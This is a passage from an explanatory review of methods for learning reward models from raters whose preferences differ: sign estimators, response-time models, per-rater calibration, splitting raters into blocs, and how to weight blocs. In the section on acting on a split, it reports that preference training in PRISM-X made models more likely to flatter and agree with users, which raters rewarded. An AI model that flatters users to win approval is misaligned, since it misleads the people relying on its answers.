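In tests with 200 simulated personas based on interviews with real people, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the true average preference from 12% to 8%. Aouad and colleagues also tried a clustering algorithm on the same data. With two clusters it did better than standard training, but with three or five it did worse, and it never matched the sign estimator. Each simulated user gave only five labels, which is little data for clustering. According to the conference summary of *The Sign Estimator*, the estimator also did better than several methods that model groups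 explicitly in later tests on real human-feedback datasets.

Response times can show how strongly people feel. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model a choice as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred response and ends when it reaches one of two boundaries. A stronger preference makes the drift faster and the decision earlier. In the earlier example, 55% of people choose A either because everyone mildly prefers it or because a keen majority outvotes a strongly opposed minority. The model predicts that decisions take about 40% less time on average in the second case.

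Echenique and colleagues prove that people's choices, together with how long they take to choose, recover the average reward even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. They tested this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The estimate had a similarity of 0.998 to the true average preference, where 1 is perfect, but the standard method already reached about 0.993. The method would be harder to use with chatbot responses, because longer responses take longer to read whatever the rater thinks of them.

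Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt to a new person without retraining. Their model receives a few of that person's choices and predicts the next one. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they prove that choices alone can leave an error however many examples the model receives. Adding response times removes the error, because under the random-walk model the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the reward difference. In an experiment on food choices by 42 people, 16 examples from unfamiliar participants gave 63.1% accuracy without times and 70.5% with them. But the proof averages the times of several people who share the same preferences, so someone must already have grouped them.

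*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) keeps a pooled reward model and gives each rater a personal scale and offset for converting rewards into scores from 0 to 100. It pulls each rater's scale and offset towards the average, more strongly for raters with little data. On 1,394 PRISM participants, this reduced the error on held-out scores by 8.58%, compared with 7.02% when each rater's scale and offset were estimated from that rater's data alone. It didn't change which response the model predicted a rater would choose, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the responses on it. The method can therefore correct for strict and lenient raters but can't represent two blocs that want opposite things.

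### Whether to act on a split

Training a separate reward for each bloc preserves minority preferences that pooling would average away. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly that developers should treat disagreement between raters as information. Pooling may also damage the reward model. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

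The main objection is that separate models could entrench the split. If members of each bloc talk only to a chatbot trained on their own side's choices, they will rarely see the answers the other side prefers, and they will later label an even narrower range of responses. No experiment described here followed people long enough to test this. *PRISM-X* provides some indirect evidence for the concern, since preference training there made models more likely to flatter and agree with users, and participants rewarded this in their ratings. The pooled model was trained on such ratings too, so avoiding blocs doesn't solve the problem.

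A developer may also mistake a difference in style for a difference in values. The groups in Gopinadh and colleagues' work differ in how long and how formal they like answers to be, and a model can make an answer longer or shorter to suit each group without changing the position it takes. If a developer found such groups among human raters and labelled them left and right, people who only wanted shorter answers might also get answers with different politics.

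People also care how a system learns their preferences. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave methods that rely on explicit judgements or stated preferences an average acceptability rating of 74.2 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences without asking 52.5. Inferring blocs falls between the two, because raters give their labels knowingly but may not expect anyone to infer a political camp from them. A more cautious use of blocs is to keep one reward model, so that users don't get different chatbots, and check its accuracy for each bloc to see whether it serves one poorly.

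Even a perfect assignment of raters to blocs doesn't determine how much each bloc should count. Suppose bloc +1 contains 80% of raters and the fitted rewards for three responses are as follows.

| Response | Bloc +1 | Bloc −1 | Average over raters | Average over blocs | Lower of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 1.2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

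Counting every rater equally favours A, counting every bloc equally favours B, and protecting whichever bloc is worse off favours C. The labels don't settle the last choice, because they determine only differences in reward. Adding 3 to all of bloc −1's rewards would fit its labels equally well, but the lower of the two blocs' rewards would then be 3 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, and the rule would favour A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this kind of ambiguity. A developer who wants to protect the worse-off bloc therefore needs a common reference point, such as a response that both blocs consider barely acceptable.

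Shirali and colleagues also describe a way to train on the average reward with every type counted equally. It keeps only comparisons judged by one rater of each type, and only when all of them agreed. If one bloc's odds of choosing A are 9 to 1 and the other's are 1 to 4, the odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are 9 to 4. Multiplying odds adds reward differences, so the agreements give the sum of the two blocs' differences, which is twice their average. In a test with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, it wastes data, because it discards disagreements, and the two blocs in the example would disagree 74% of the time.

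Someone still has to choose the weights. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weight for each person as the natural default, but they call the choice a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Weighting raters equally can also misrepresent the public. If recruitment produced an 80:20 pool from an evenly divided population, the average over raters would favour A, but the average over the population would favour B.
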